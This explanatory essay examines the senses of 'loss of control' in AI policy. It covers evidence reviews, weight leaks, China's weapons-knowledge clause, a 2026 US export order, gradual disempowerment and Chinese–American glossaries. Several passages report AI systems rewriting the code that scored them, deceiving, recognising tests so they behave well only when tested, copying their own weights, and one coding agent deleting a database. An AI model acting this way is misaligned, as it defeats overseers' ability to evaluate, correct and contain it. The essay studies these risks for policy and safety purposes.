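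Three raters scored each study separately and settled differences by majority vote. If a study was rated "insufficient" on any of the three kinds of validity, its evidence counted as "speculative". If most of its scores were "proceed with caution", its evidence made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the results. A "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" rating required "reasonable" scores on at least two kinds of validity. Only one study met this standard, and its results were evidence against situational awareness.

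Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Strategic deception had the most evidence, with seven assessments, most of them positive. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because the two studies of it disagreed, and situational awareness was rated weakly implausible. Uuk and colleagues describe the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", but they did not calculate this from the eight results because nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine.

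"Weakly plausible" means that the results point towards a risk but the studies have serious limitations. The phrase gives no probability, though it is easily misread as "unlikely". In one experiment on reward hacking, models that had learned to exploit simple flaws went on to rewrite the code that scored them, without being trained to do so. They did this less than 1% of the time, and only after a training programme designed to encourage gaming, but further training against the behaviour did not eliminate it. The low rate in this artificial setting does not show how common the behaviour would be elsewhere.

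Better studies may not always be possible. The most realistic way to test whether a model can copy itself across the internet and survive would be to let it try, and responsible researchers will not do that. Uuk and colleagues therefore suggest that strong external validity may be impossible to achieve for the most dangerous properties. If they are right, a regulator who waits for evidence rated "highly plausible" might not act until a developer has already lost control.

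The ratings also depend on judgement. When Uuk and colleagues considered how a stricter rater might have scored the same studies, only strategic deception remained weakly plausible, and five other properties fell to speculative. With a more generous rater, agency and strategic deception rose to highly plausible. Only situational awareness switched from implausible to plausible, with a rating of highly implausible under strict scoring and weakly plausible under generous scoring.

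The study's cut-off date also makes its finding against situational awareness a poor guide to newer models. Uuk and colleagues searched for studies until August 2025 and assessed evidence about systems available up to the middle of that year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. According to the Singapore Consensus, Apollo Research saw so much of this in a later Claude model that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness, and a model might do it from memory, without any deeper knowledge of itself. But it may be the part that matters most to a developer trying to keep control, because a model that recognises a test can behave well just for the test. Uuk and colleagues expect their ratings to change as models and tests improve,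 and ask policymakers to treat the results as a baseline for monitoring, not an upper limit on the risk.

The study also covers only part of what people call loss of control. Uuk and colleagues looked at systems that resist oversight and seek power without anyone intending them to. They did not assess passive loss of control, developers' ability to keep model weights secure, or governments' ability to stop capabilities from spreading. Their verdict is therefore evidence about only part of the system sense. A system that is merely unpredictable could meet their definition, but it falls outside the evidence they assessed. The agent that deleted the database is probably such a system, since nothing in Stix and colleagues' account suggests that it was seeking power.

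## Do leaked models and spreading weapons knowledge count?

Uuk and colleagues left out the custody sense, in which a company loses control of a model, and the proliferation sense, in which a state loses control of a dangerous capability. Either can happen even if every AI system involved does exactly what its user asks.

### Why nobody can recall copied weights

Most people who use the leading models never have a copy of one. They send requests to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only the answers. The developer can therefore log requests, close accounts, add filters or switch the model off. On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received a US government order concerning two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling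 both for all customers.

The switch would not have worked on a copy that somebody else held, because each copy of the weights is complete and runs without contacting the developer. A court can order people to delete their copies, but only the people it knows about, and anyone who keeps a copy can share it again. The copies don't include filters that run on the developer's servers, and whoever holds the weights can remove the model's trained refusals with further training.

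Practical limits reduce the damage an outsider can do with a copy, but they don't give the developer its control back. The largest models need expensive chips to run, and a stolen model soon becomes dated because open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing the file, and hobbyists soon had a small version running on laptops. In July Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, so it had lost control over something it was nearly ready to give away. A laboratory that means to keep its weights secret would lose much more from a leak.

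Companies plan against such losses. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists "model weight security" as a common element. This means keeping the weights away from unauthorised people.

### One server, four routes

If a company finds the complete weights of its best model on a stranger's server in another country, it cannot learn what went wrong by examining the file, because the file is the same however it got there.

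The simplest explanation is that thieves broke into the company's network and copied the model file. In that case, the company lost control of the model to the thieves, and the model itself played no part in the theft.

Weights can also leak when an employee authorized to handle them sends them to a friend. The company's access controls didn't fail in this case, but the company gave access to the wrong person. If the friend then posts the file publicly, neither the company nor the employee can recall it. The LLaMA leak was similar, except that Meta had sent the weights to outside researchers.

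The company may also have published the weights itself. It would be odd to say that it lost control on the day of release, since it chose to release them. The phrase fits better if the company later decides that the model is too dangerous and wants it back. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University on the misuse of AI by non-state groups, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a common criticism of open release, which is that developers can barely see what people do with a published model and so become less able to step in. A government that wanted the weights to stay private may have lost control on the first day, even if the company doesn't regret the release.

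In the last version, the model copied itself to the server without anyone's permission. This is the only version in which the system misbehaved, so both the system and custody senses apply. The lack of permission matters because if an intruder had broken into the network and told the model to send out its own weights, the incident would mainly be a theft, with the model as the tool.

| Route | Who lost control? | Who has it now? | Did the system misbehave? |
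|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The company | The thief | No |
| Employee's leak | The company | Whoever received the file | No |
| Deliberate release | Nobody at first; the company, if it later wants the model back | Everyone who downloaded it | No |
| Self-copying | The company | The server's owner, or perhaps nobody | Yes |

"Perhaps nobody" is there because the server's owner may not know the model is running. This is the only case that might meet the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s condition of a system outside anyone's control, and even then the owner could shut the model down after noticing it.

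The company also has to respond differently. After a theft or leak, it should look for the person responsible and repair its security, and it can keep using its own copy of the model. If the model copied itself, the company's own copy may try to do so again, so the company has a good reason to switch it off.

### China's clause on weapons knowledge

In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee, TC260, applied the phrase "loss of control" to something that is not an AI system. It did so in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which it published with the country's computer emergency response centre. Both bodies answer to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator (Sheehan and Singer 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The framework is not binding, but the committee had already turned parts of the first version into technical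 standards. It has since produced a Framework 3.0, which Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered in September 2026.

Among the risks in version 2.0 is "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes the whole entry in Chinese and English. TC260's reasoning has four steps:

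1. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which include basic theory about these weapons.
2. Many systems add *retrieval-augmented generation*, which means that they look up documents and use them in their answers.
3. Without effective management, extremists and terrorists could use such systems to learn how to design, make and use the weapons.
4. Existing control systems would then stop working, and threats to peace and security would grow everywhere.

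The English versions differ on the last step. In the glossary's translation, control systems become "ineffective", which is close to the Chinese. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article (Jiang, 2025), uses the phrase "undermining existing control regimes", which is milder because an undermined regime may still work.

A model that explains a weapon to a terrorist is doing what its user asked, so no AI system disobeys anyone. The knowledge gets out of control, and the Chinese word *shikong* covers this because it also means "out of control". TC260 treats an AI that seeks power and competes with humans for control as a separate risk.

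The entry does not specify whose control systems would fail, but they are presumably those of states, acting alone or through treaties. In the collection by Lu and colleagues, Zheng Lefeng describes how such a system works for nuclear weapons. Governments restrict the key materials and technology, and each government is responsible for the laboratories, companies and individuals on its territory. Zheng doubts that this can be copied for AI, because models, data and computing power are spread across civilian industry.

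The third step in the argument is the weakest, because knowing how a weapon works is not enough to make one. A terrorist with a perfect explanation of a nuclear bomb would still need the nuclear material. Another contributor to the collection, Qi Haotian, argues that AI tools for biological design become highly dangerous only when combined with other failures, such as poorly supervised laboratories and materials that people can obtain across borders. The gap between knowing how a weapon works and being able to make one may be smaller for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. Xiao Qian cites a RAND report from December 2025 in which three models released in 2024 gave fairly accurate technical guidance on recovering a live virus. Such guidance used to require an expert, though it is still only part of the work.

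A year earlier, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) had listed the same danger under "misuse of dual-use items and technologies", meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The concern was that AI would make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain weapons. The 2025 version added the training data, the retrieval tools and the failing control systems, and changed the heading to loss of control.

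The main technical remedy hardly changed. Both versions tell developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. This suggests the new heading did not come from a new idea about what to do. The remedy also addresses only the first step of the argument, because a model that was not trained on a document can still retrieve it later.

Excluding the data matters most for open-weight models, since it is one of the few precautions that stay with a model after its release. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 warned that flaws in a base model could spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". It proposed better assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Such assessment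 would do little about a criminal who has already downloaded the weights. But the Chinese government has generally supported open models, and restricting their release would have been a much bigger step.

English-language texts usually treat the spread of weapons knowledge as a separate risk from loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* puts help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats under misuse, and has a separate category for misalignment. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* treats chemical and biological risks as one domain and loss of control as another. The EU's Code of Practice also lists the two separately.

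Chinese texts also disagree with each other about the weapons risk, so the difference is not simply one between China and the West. Lu and colleagues, writing in Chinese, call the risk misuse throughout. Their contributors include Li Qiang, the legal scholar who wrote the Tsinghua glossary entry. In that entry, Li defines loss of control as an AI system failing to follow human-intended objectives, or humans being unable to oversee it effectively, and then lists the weapons clause under that definition. The clause does not fit the definition very well, because a model can spread weapons knowledge when its operator is able to oversee it but doesn't.

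### What the US government tried to control in June 2026

The order Anthropic received on 12 June came from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This applied anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it blocked access for everyone.

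Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had often sent such letters to stop chip exports to particular customers in China, but had never used one so broadly. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models.

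Anthropic understood the trigger to be a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that somebody had used to make Fable 5 look for software flaws. The company replied that the method had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that two weeks later Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence for Mythos 5, after the department had evaluated what he called "diversion risks". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

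The government was trying to control who had the capability, which is control in the proliferation sense. It restricted who could use the model, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the decision rested on "the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). A jailbreak might suggest the system sense, because the model did something its developer had trained it to refuse, but the government did not order Anthropic to correct the model's behaviour. Custody was not the issue either, since there was no suggestion that the weights had left Anthropic's servers.

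To do so, it claimed a power that it may not have had. The June order treated an answer sent to a foreign user as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the same bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export unless technology or source code was transferred. An earlier rule, from January 2025, had covered model weights but not the use of a model. A bill before Congress would give the bureau authority over remote access, which implies that it did not already have that authority. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

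The order worked only because Anthropic still had custody of the weights. If the company had published them in May, the same letter in June would have recovered nothing. A state's control over a capability may therefore depend on a private company's control over a file. This is the best reason to consider the two senses of "loss of control" together, even though a different party loses control in each.

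Securing one model, even perfectly, will not stop the spread of a capability that others already have. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, could do the same things as the restricted model. If they could, the government had restricted one supplier while the capability remained available elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying that other models could do the same things, and it had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities. The government said it had made its own assessment.

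The American order and the Chinese clause address the same kind of loss, but TC260 worried about terrorists and extremists, while Lutnick worried about foreign military intelligence, including China's. In its 2024 framework, TC260 had also listed other countries' export restrictions as a risk to the AI supply chain, though those governments use them to try to keep control. China has since introduced AI export controls of its own, although Concordia AI judged in October 2026 that they would not end open-weight releases.

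### Should these events count as loss of control?

There is a good case for counting leaked models as a loss of control. After a leak, the company can no longer decide who uses its model, which fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase. The nuclear industry already uses the same phrase for missing radioactive material. The loss is also about as permanent as any in AI, whereas engineers can usually stop a disobedient agent.

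Custody of the weights also matters for the system sense of loss of control. Suppose a developer discovers that a model has a hidden tendency to deceive its users. It can withdraw the model the same day if every copy is on its own servers, but it can only publish a warning if the weights are public. A safety plan that relies on shutting a model down therefore also relies on keeping its weights secure.

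The case against counting them is mostly practical. Better locks and staff vetting prevent leaks but do nothing about a model that resists its operators, so a ministry that puts both problems under one heading may hire the wrong people. If every regretted release counted as a loss of control, the yearly count could also rise steeply without any system misbehaving, and many readers would take the figure as evidence that AI is escaping its makers. Security teams already have clear words for these events, such as "theft" and "leak", which also indicate how the weights got out.

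On balance, a leak is a real loss of control, but it is a company losing control of its property, and a text that counts leaks should make that clear. Deliberate release is a weaker case because the company chose it.

The spread of weapons knowledge is an even weaker case of loss of control. Unlike "misuse", the phrase "loss of control over knowledge" leaves out the person who wants the weapon. It also assumes that states already controlled the knowledge. They kept some of it secret, but much of the basic theory that TC260 worries about was in textbooks and journals long before anyone trained a model on it. States have controlled materials and equipment much better. If AI helps people get around those controls, a state will have lost control that it actually had.

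## Can humanity lose control while every AI system obeys?

In the societal sense of "loss of control", people hand decisions to AI systems that follow their instructions, and eventually find that they can no longer change society's direction. There may be nobody who took that control from them, whereas when weights leak or weapons knowledge spreads, somebody gains what a company or a state has lost.

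The closest official category is passive loss of control. In 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described two versions of it, both beginning with people delegating important decisions to AI. In one, the systems' decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for anybody to check. In the other, people could check the decisions but stop doing so, because they trust the systems and nobody makes them check. A company that fears falling behind its rivals may also delegate more than it would like. The report's chapter on loss of control then focused on the active kind, which is more commonly discussed, and noted that the passive kind had received "particularly limited study".

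For passive loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on its section on human autonomy, where most of the evidence is about individuals. In one clinical study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after they started using it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The Report calls the idea that such effects could build up across a whole society "highly speculative" and says researchers lack methods to measure it. That seems fair, because evidence that clinicians lost some skill does little to show that a country could lose control of its direction.

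Passive loss of control is also narrower than the societal sense, because it concerns control over AI systems. A single hospital can passively lose control of a diagnostic tool if its staff stop checking it. A society might lose control even if every company and ministry checked its AI systems carefully and got what it had asked for, because the combined result could be something that nobody wanted or could stop.

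### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how this could happen. They begin with why economies, governments and cultures serve people. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting companies, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions depend on people. When they wrote, consumer spending made up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for work had stayed near 60% for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Ideas also need people to pass them on, so ideas that ruined their believers tended to disappear with them.

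In the second step, AI replaces people in these roles. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other work. AI may compete with people at nearly all cognitive work, including the jobs they would have moved on to. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that keeps a person in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments. The replacement can begin before AI can do the work, because people who expect a job to vanish stop training for it.

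Institutions that no longer depend on people have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army without taxing ordinary citizens, who therefore take less part in politics. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position, and with automated surveillance and weapons it would also need fewer soldiers. The comparison makes the mechanism believable but doesn't show that it is inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

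Kulveit and colleagues' example from culture is "Sydney," a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. They cite it because it spread partly by being easy for machines to reproduce, whereas ideas used to spread only if people found some use or appeal in them.

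The final step of the argument is that institutions influence each other in both directions, so a healthy state cannot be relied on to rein in a harmful economy, or the reverse. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one institution can also move it to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Nobody starves, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, which gives the state leverage over them. This is the most troubling part of the argument, because a guaranteed income is the remedy many people would try first.

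*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a simpler account of gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces workers until people cannot afford basic necessities. It classes the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents, and concludes that much of the risk management has to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. A guaranteed income would solve the problem if it were only poverty, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose control even if they were well fed.

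Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative* disempowerment when people stay rich, or get richer, while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The model is an illustration, not a forecast, but if it is roughly right, rising wages would not be evidence that the danger had passed.

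"Gradual Disempowerment" concludes that humanity's loss of control could be permanent and might even end in human extinction. That outcome requires AI to replace people almost completely, and the economy, culture and state all to stop serving them. If some essential work still needed people, they could use the threat of refusing to do it as leverage.

### An agency that cannot check its own decisions

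Kulveit and colleagues describe people gradually losing influence, but it is hard to tell from their account when an institution has lost control. Chin and colleagues offer a more useful definition for this purpose: control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes lucky outcomes, such as winning the lottery, and outcomes that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise.

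Chin and colleagues give four conditions for being in control. A hypothetical benefits agency shows how they work. Its AI system decides 40,000 claims a day and follows its instructions exactly, and the agency can switch the system off at any time.

The first condition is that the agency can set goals and change them. When Parliament decides that carers should qualify for support sooner, officials can't say what the change would cost or whom it would affect, because nobody at the agency still knows how the current rules work in practice. So they rely on targets that the system already reports, such as processing time.

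The agency also needs a working *control loop*, in which it repeatedly notices what is happening, decides what to do and does it. But it learns about mistakes only from appeals, so it cannot correct wrong refusals that people don't appeal.

The third condition is *requisite variety*, cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby's term for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The agency's twelve reviewers can each examine 30 files a day, which together is fewer than one in every hundred decisions. Then claimants start using AI to write their appeals, and the number of appeals doubles. Chin and colleagues give real cases of this kind, including courts swamped with fake evidence and journals swamped with fake submissions, both generated by AI, though no AI system gained power over the courts or the journals.

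Finally, the parts of the agency need goals that support its overall purpose, which is to make payments to people who are entitled to them. Its fraud unit has a separate AI system that scores well by stopping payments, so the agency fails at its purpose even though the system does its job. Chin and colleagues cite a Dutch case in which AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud.

This agency has arguably not lost control under the definition in the EU's Code of Practice, since it can still direct, modify and shut down its AI. But if it shut the AI down, 40,000 claims a day would go undecided, because the staff who used to decide them have left. Chin and colleagues' definition fits this case better, as the agency can no longer reliably do what it sets out to do.

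Chin and colleagues stress that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. If the government can still hire and train new caseworkers, the problem is limited to one badly run agency. The loss would become societal if so many institutions were in this state that the government no longer had the people or the knowledge to repair them.

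### Was there any control to lose?

Some writers think humanity cannot lose control because it never had it. Chin and colleagues attribute this argument to Lee (2021) and discuss a more thorough 2025 version by Watson and Brezovec. Watson and Brezovec argue that a political system runs on its own internal logic, which outsiders can disturb but never command, so control was always a fantasy. They instead recommend "attunement", which means observing how a system works and intervening in ways that fit its logic.

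Chin and colleagues reply that attunement is very close to what they mean by control. A government that watches its economy, adjusts incentives and reliably gets roughly what it wanted is in control, though imperfectly. They add that without the concept of control, we could not distinguish that government from one whose interventions achieve nothing.

This sense of control works well for governments and companies but less well for humanity, which has no parliament and rarely sets itself a goal. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require humanity to have been in control in that sense. They claim that people have some influence now and could have far less, and they acknowledge that existing institutions don't completely satisfy people's wishes.

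The objection does reveal a problem with the word "humanity". If the owners of a few AI companies came to direct everything, most people would lose control, but humanity, strictly speaking, would not, because some humans would still have it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this danger from the danger of power passing to AI systems themselves. The two may need different remedies. Breaking up a monopoly would help against a few powerful owners, but would do little if competition was forcing every company to automate.

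### Can politics deal with it?

To address the risk that humanity could lose influence over its economy, culture and government, Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with measurement. Statisticians could report AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. Researchers could track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend unsupervised, and how much of the most popular content people still create. These measures indicate influence only indirectly, since a company might let AI make thousands of decisions that its directors could easily reverse.

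The proposed remedies include requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to evade a rule the more it costs them, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind other countries.

So the societal sense is too broad to guide policy for society as a whole, but it can still guide policy for a single institution. The benefits agency could keep enough trained staff to decide urgent claims by hand. It could also run what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "reliance drills", for example by planting errors to see whether its reviewers catch them.

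Governments already have policies on unemployment, monopolies and elections, and it isn't obvious that they need a separate category for this kind of loss of control. The best reason to have one is that solving one department's problem can create a problem for another. A labour ministry would count a guaranteed income as a success if it reduced poverty, even if it also weakened taxpayers' hold over the state.

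Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues underestimate the effect of politics. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which Jedlička finds implausible. People respond to what they expect a technology to do, sometimes before it does anything, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Jedlička expects protest movements and counter-movements to form and countries to adopt AI at different speeds, so a gradual trend could stall, reverse or turn into open conflict.

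Jedlička also complains that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. That isn't quite right, since they spend a section on whether institutions could keep one another in check. But they conclude that this would probably fail. They think popular resistance would probably fail too, because it relies on institutions needing people, and AI removes that need. A strike works only if the employer needs workers, and a government with good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it grew.

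The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Ordinary politics may be enough if people push back while employers and governments still need them, but it may be too late if they wait until they feel the loss. Rising prosperity would give them little reason to act sooner. Jedlička also leaves open a bad outcome, since the social conflict that interrupts gradual disempowerment could itself be a disaster.

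AI might also help people keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with a fast-moving economy. In the benefits agency, AI reviewers could examine all 40,000 decisions and pass the doubtful ones to a person. People could even end up with more control than before under Chin and colleagues' definition, which does not require them to do the work or control the AI directly.

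But Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system faithful to its owner is not enough. A company with perfectly obedient AI can replace its staff sooner and lobby more effectively. Delegates would help people who lack time or expertise, which is much of the trouble at the agency, but they could not give people bargaining power. If an employer has no use for human workers, even a very skilled negotiator will not get them a pay rise.

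### Who leaves this sense out?

Several studies of loss of control set aside the societal sense, mostly for practical reasons. Barrett and colleagues list gradual disempowerment among the meanings they found, but their method covers only a simple control system in everyday operation. They leave systems "where no single controller exists", which would include a society, for later.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the 2026 Report's definition because it limits emergency planning to catastrophic and existential risks. Gradual disempowerment could be severe enough to qualify, and the paper lists the "complete marginalization of humanity" among the possible results of losing control. But the definition also requires AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control, which excludes disempowerment by obedient systems. Emergency teams would also have trouble responding to a gradual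 process, since there may be no clear point at which to call them.

The review of experiments by Uuk and colleagues does not cover the decline of a whole society's influence. No laboratory could reproduce such a decline, so we can infer little from its absence about how likely it is.

On 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They warn that individuals, organisations and societies are becoming increasingly dependent on AI, and they want stronger testing and human oversight for deployments that would be difficult to reverse. This is close to the societal sense of "loss of control", but the abstract refers to "human agency" and "strategic dependencies" and does not use that phrase. Some of the dependence they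 want to reduce is also on the companies and non-European actors that develop AI, so people elsewhere would have any control that Europe lost in this way.

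## Does the Chinese word shikong mean the same thing?

The usual Chinese translation of "loss of control" is *shikong* (失控). Two glossary entries, one American and one Chinese, allow a direct comparison of the two terms. Both came out on 20 January 2026. They come from an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security between experts convened by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

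### Why the two teams wrote separate glossaries

The dialogue began in October 2019. At Brookings' webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Colin Kahl, who led the American team, recalled that participants soon noticed they had no shared definitions of key terms, which made it hard to know exactly what the other side thought. They could have negotiated a single glossary. Xiao Qian of CISS pointed out that five nuclear powers, including China and the United States, had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, but only after ten years of difficult discussions.

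Instead, each team wrote its own definitions. Brookings (2024) says the aim was to understand precisely what the other side means by a term. Dong Ting, who worked on terminology for the Chinese team, told the webinar that the exercise showed where and why the two sides perceive risk differently. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams proposed 20 risk-related terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025 and then each defined nine of them. The China Daily report *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025) calls the result a "shared glossary", but the teams shared only the list of terms.

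Parallel glossaries suit a term like "loss of control". A joint definition would probably have hidden the negotiators' differences from readers. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, described a related benefit of some early memos in which each side wrote down how it thought AI could fail. If each country believes that the other doesn't understand the dangers, both have a reason to cut corners on safety and rush ahead. The drawback of parallel glossaries is that they don't bind anyone. The American team states that its definitions are not official and that government policy overrides them.

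### The two entries compared

The American entry, a single sentence, uses the term in the system sense. It defines loss of control as "A context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system", and lists misalignment and a capability for deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible reasons.

Li Qiang, a scholar of military law (not China's premier of the same name), wrote the several-page Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's second set of risk terms. Li reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of *shikong* for AI, and so starts from the ordinary meaning of control: mastering something and keeping it within bounds. Li then defines *shikong* as any failure to reach the required level of control. This has two dimensions. A thing may stop working according to the rules or people's wishes, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it.

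Li's definition for AI covers both dimensions.

| | American entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| **What fails** | Humans' ability to direct or oversee the system | The system's pursuit of intended objectives, or humans' ability to oversee it and intervene |
| **Causes mentioned** | Misalignment, deception, self-improvement, self-replication | Mismatched objectives, failures of resource management, drift as the system evolves; also a sudden leap in intelligence |
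| **Must recovery be difficult?** | No | No |
| **Does it cover weapons knowledge?** | No | Yes, in a sub-entry |
| **Remedies** | None | Human control, guardrails, regular testing, limits on how people use AI |

Li's condition about oversight and intervention is close to the American definition, but the condition about intended objectives is much broader. The coding agent that wiped a company's database meets the broader condition because nobody intended the deletion, even though stopping the agent was easy. A translation program that mistranslates a contract would meet it too. Li adds that *shikong* typically appears as abnormal behaviour, perhaps to exclude everyday mistakes, but the definition does not require the behaviour to be abnormal.

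The American wording has a different problem. Being "unable to direct or oversee" a system could mean being able to do neither, or being unable to do at least one of them. Engineers who can watch everything a system does but cannot change its course have lost control only on the second reading. Li's wording is clearer on this point because it requires effective oversight *and* intervention.

The two teams also picture the danger differently. Li does not mention deception but quotes a scenario from TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in which an AI system suddenly becomes far more intelligent, copies itself, develops self-awareness and competes with humans for control. The American team does not mention self-awareness. A system could deceive its operators or copy itself without being aware of anything, so an official who took the Chinese scenario literally might wait for signs of self-awareness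 that never appear. But Li uses the scenario only as a reference point and does not make self-awareness part of the definition.

The largest difference is Li's sub-entry on weapons knowledge, which has no American equivalent. But the American team uses similar words for something other than a disobedient AI system. Its glossary has separate entries for loss of control and for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which includes situations where governments can no longer tell which of their own actions will escalate a conflict. The AI might be working perfectly in such a crisis.

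### A machine can be the subject of *shikong*

Grammar partly explains why *shikong* is so broad. In English, people lose control of a machine, while in Chinese the machine itself can *shikong*, much as an English speaker might say that it "goes out of control". A writer using the word this way does not have to mention anyone who had control before. *Who Takes the Blame if AI Goes Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, does this in its title.

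This causes trouble for translators. One measure in Li's entry is to prevent AI *shikong* incidents, which the English version translates as "incidents where AI loses control". That wording suggests the AI had been in control. Elsewhere in the entry, *shikong* risks are translated as "uncontrolled risks", which could mean any risks that nobody has dealt with.

Kripke suggested checking whether other languages use separate words for the different senses, and in Chinese the result is mixed. Chinese writers can use *shikong* both for a system that escapes its operators and for weapons knowledge that spreads, which supports the view that the term is general rather than ambiguous. But they also have a narrower expression, *tuoli renlei kongzhi*, "breaking away from human control". TC260 uses it in the heading for the scenario about self-aware AI, and uses *shikong* in the heading for the weapons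 clause. The English version of the glossary has "loss of human control" in one heading and "loss of control" in the other, so English readers see a closer connection between the two risks than Chinese readers do. However, TC260 also uses *shikong* for risks that threaten human survival, so it doesn't keep the two expressions strictly separate.

### When an AI system takes the place of an armed group

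At the end of the entry, Li offers two tests from international law that could help define control. Lawyers use them to decide whether a state is responsible for what an armed group does, for example when a government funds rebels in a neighbouring country and the rebels massacre the people of a village.

Under the test of *overall control*, the government controls the rebels if it organises, coordinates or plans their military actions, in addition to financing, training, equipping or supporting them. It need not have known about the massacre. Under the test of *effective control*, as Li summarises it, somebody would have to prove that the government directly ordered the particular act. The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard of this kind in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The court did not hold the United States responsible for abuses by the contra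 rebels, although the United States had financed, trained and equipped them.

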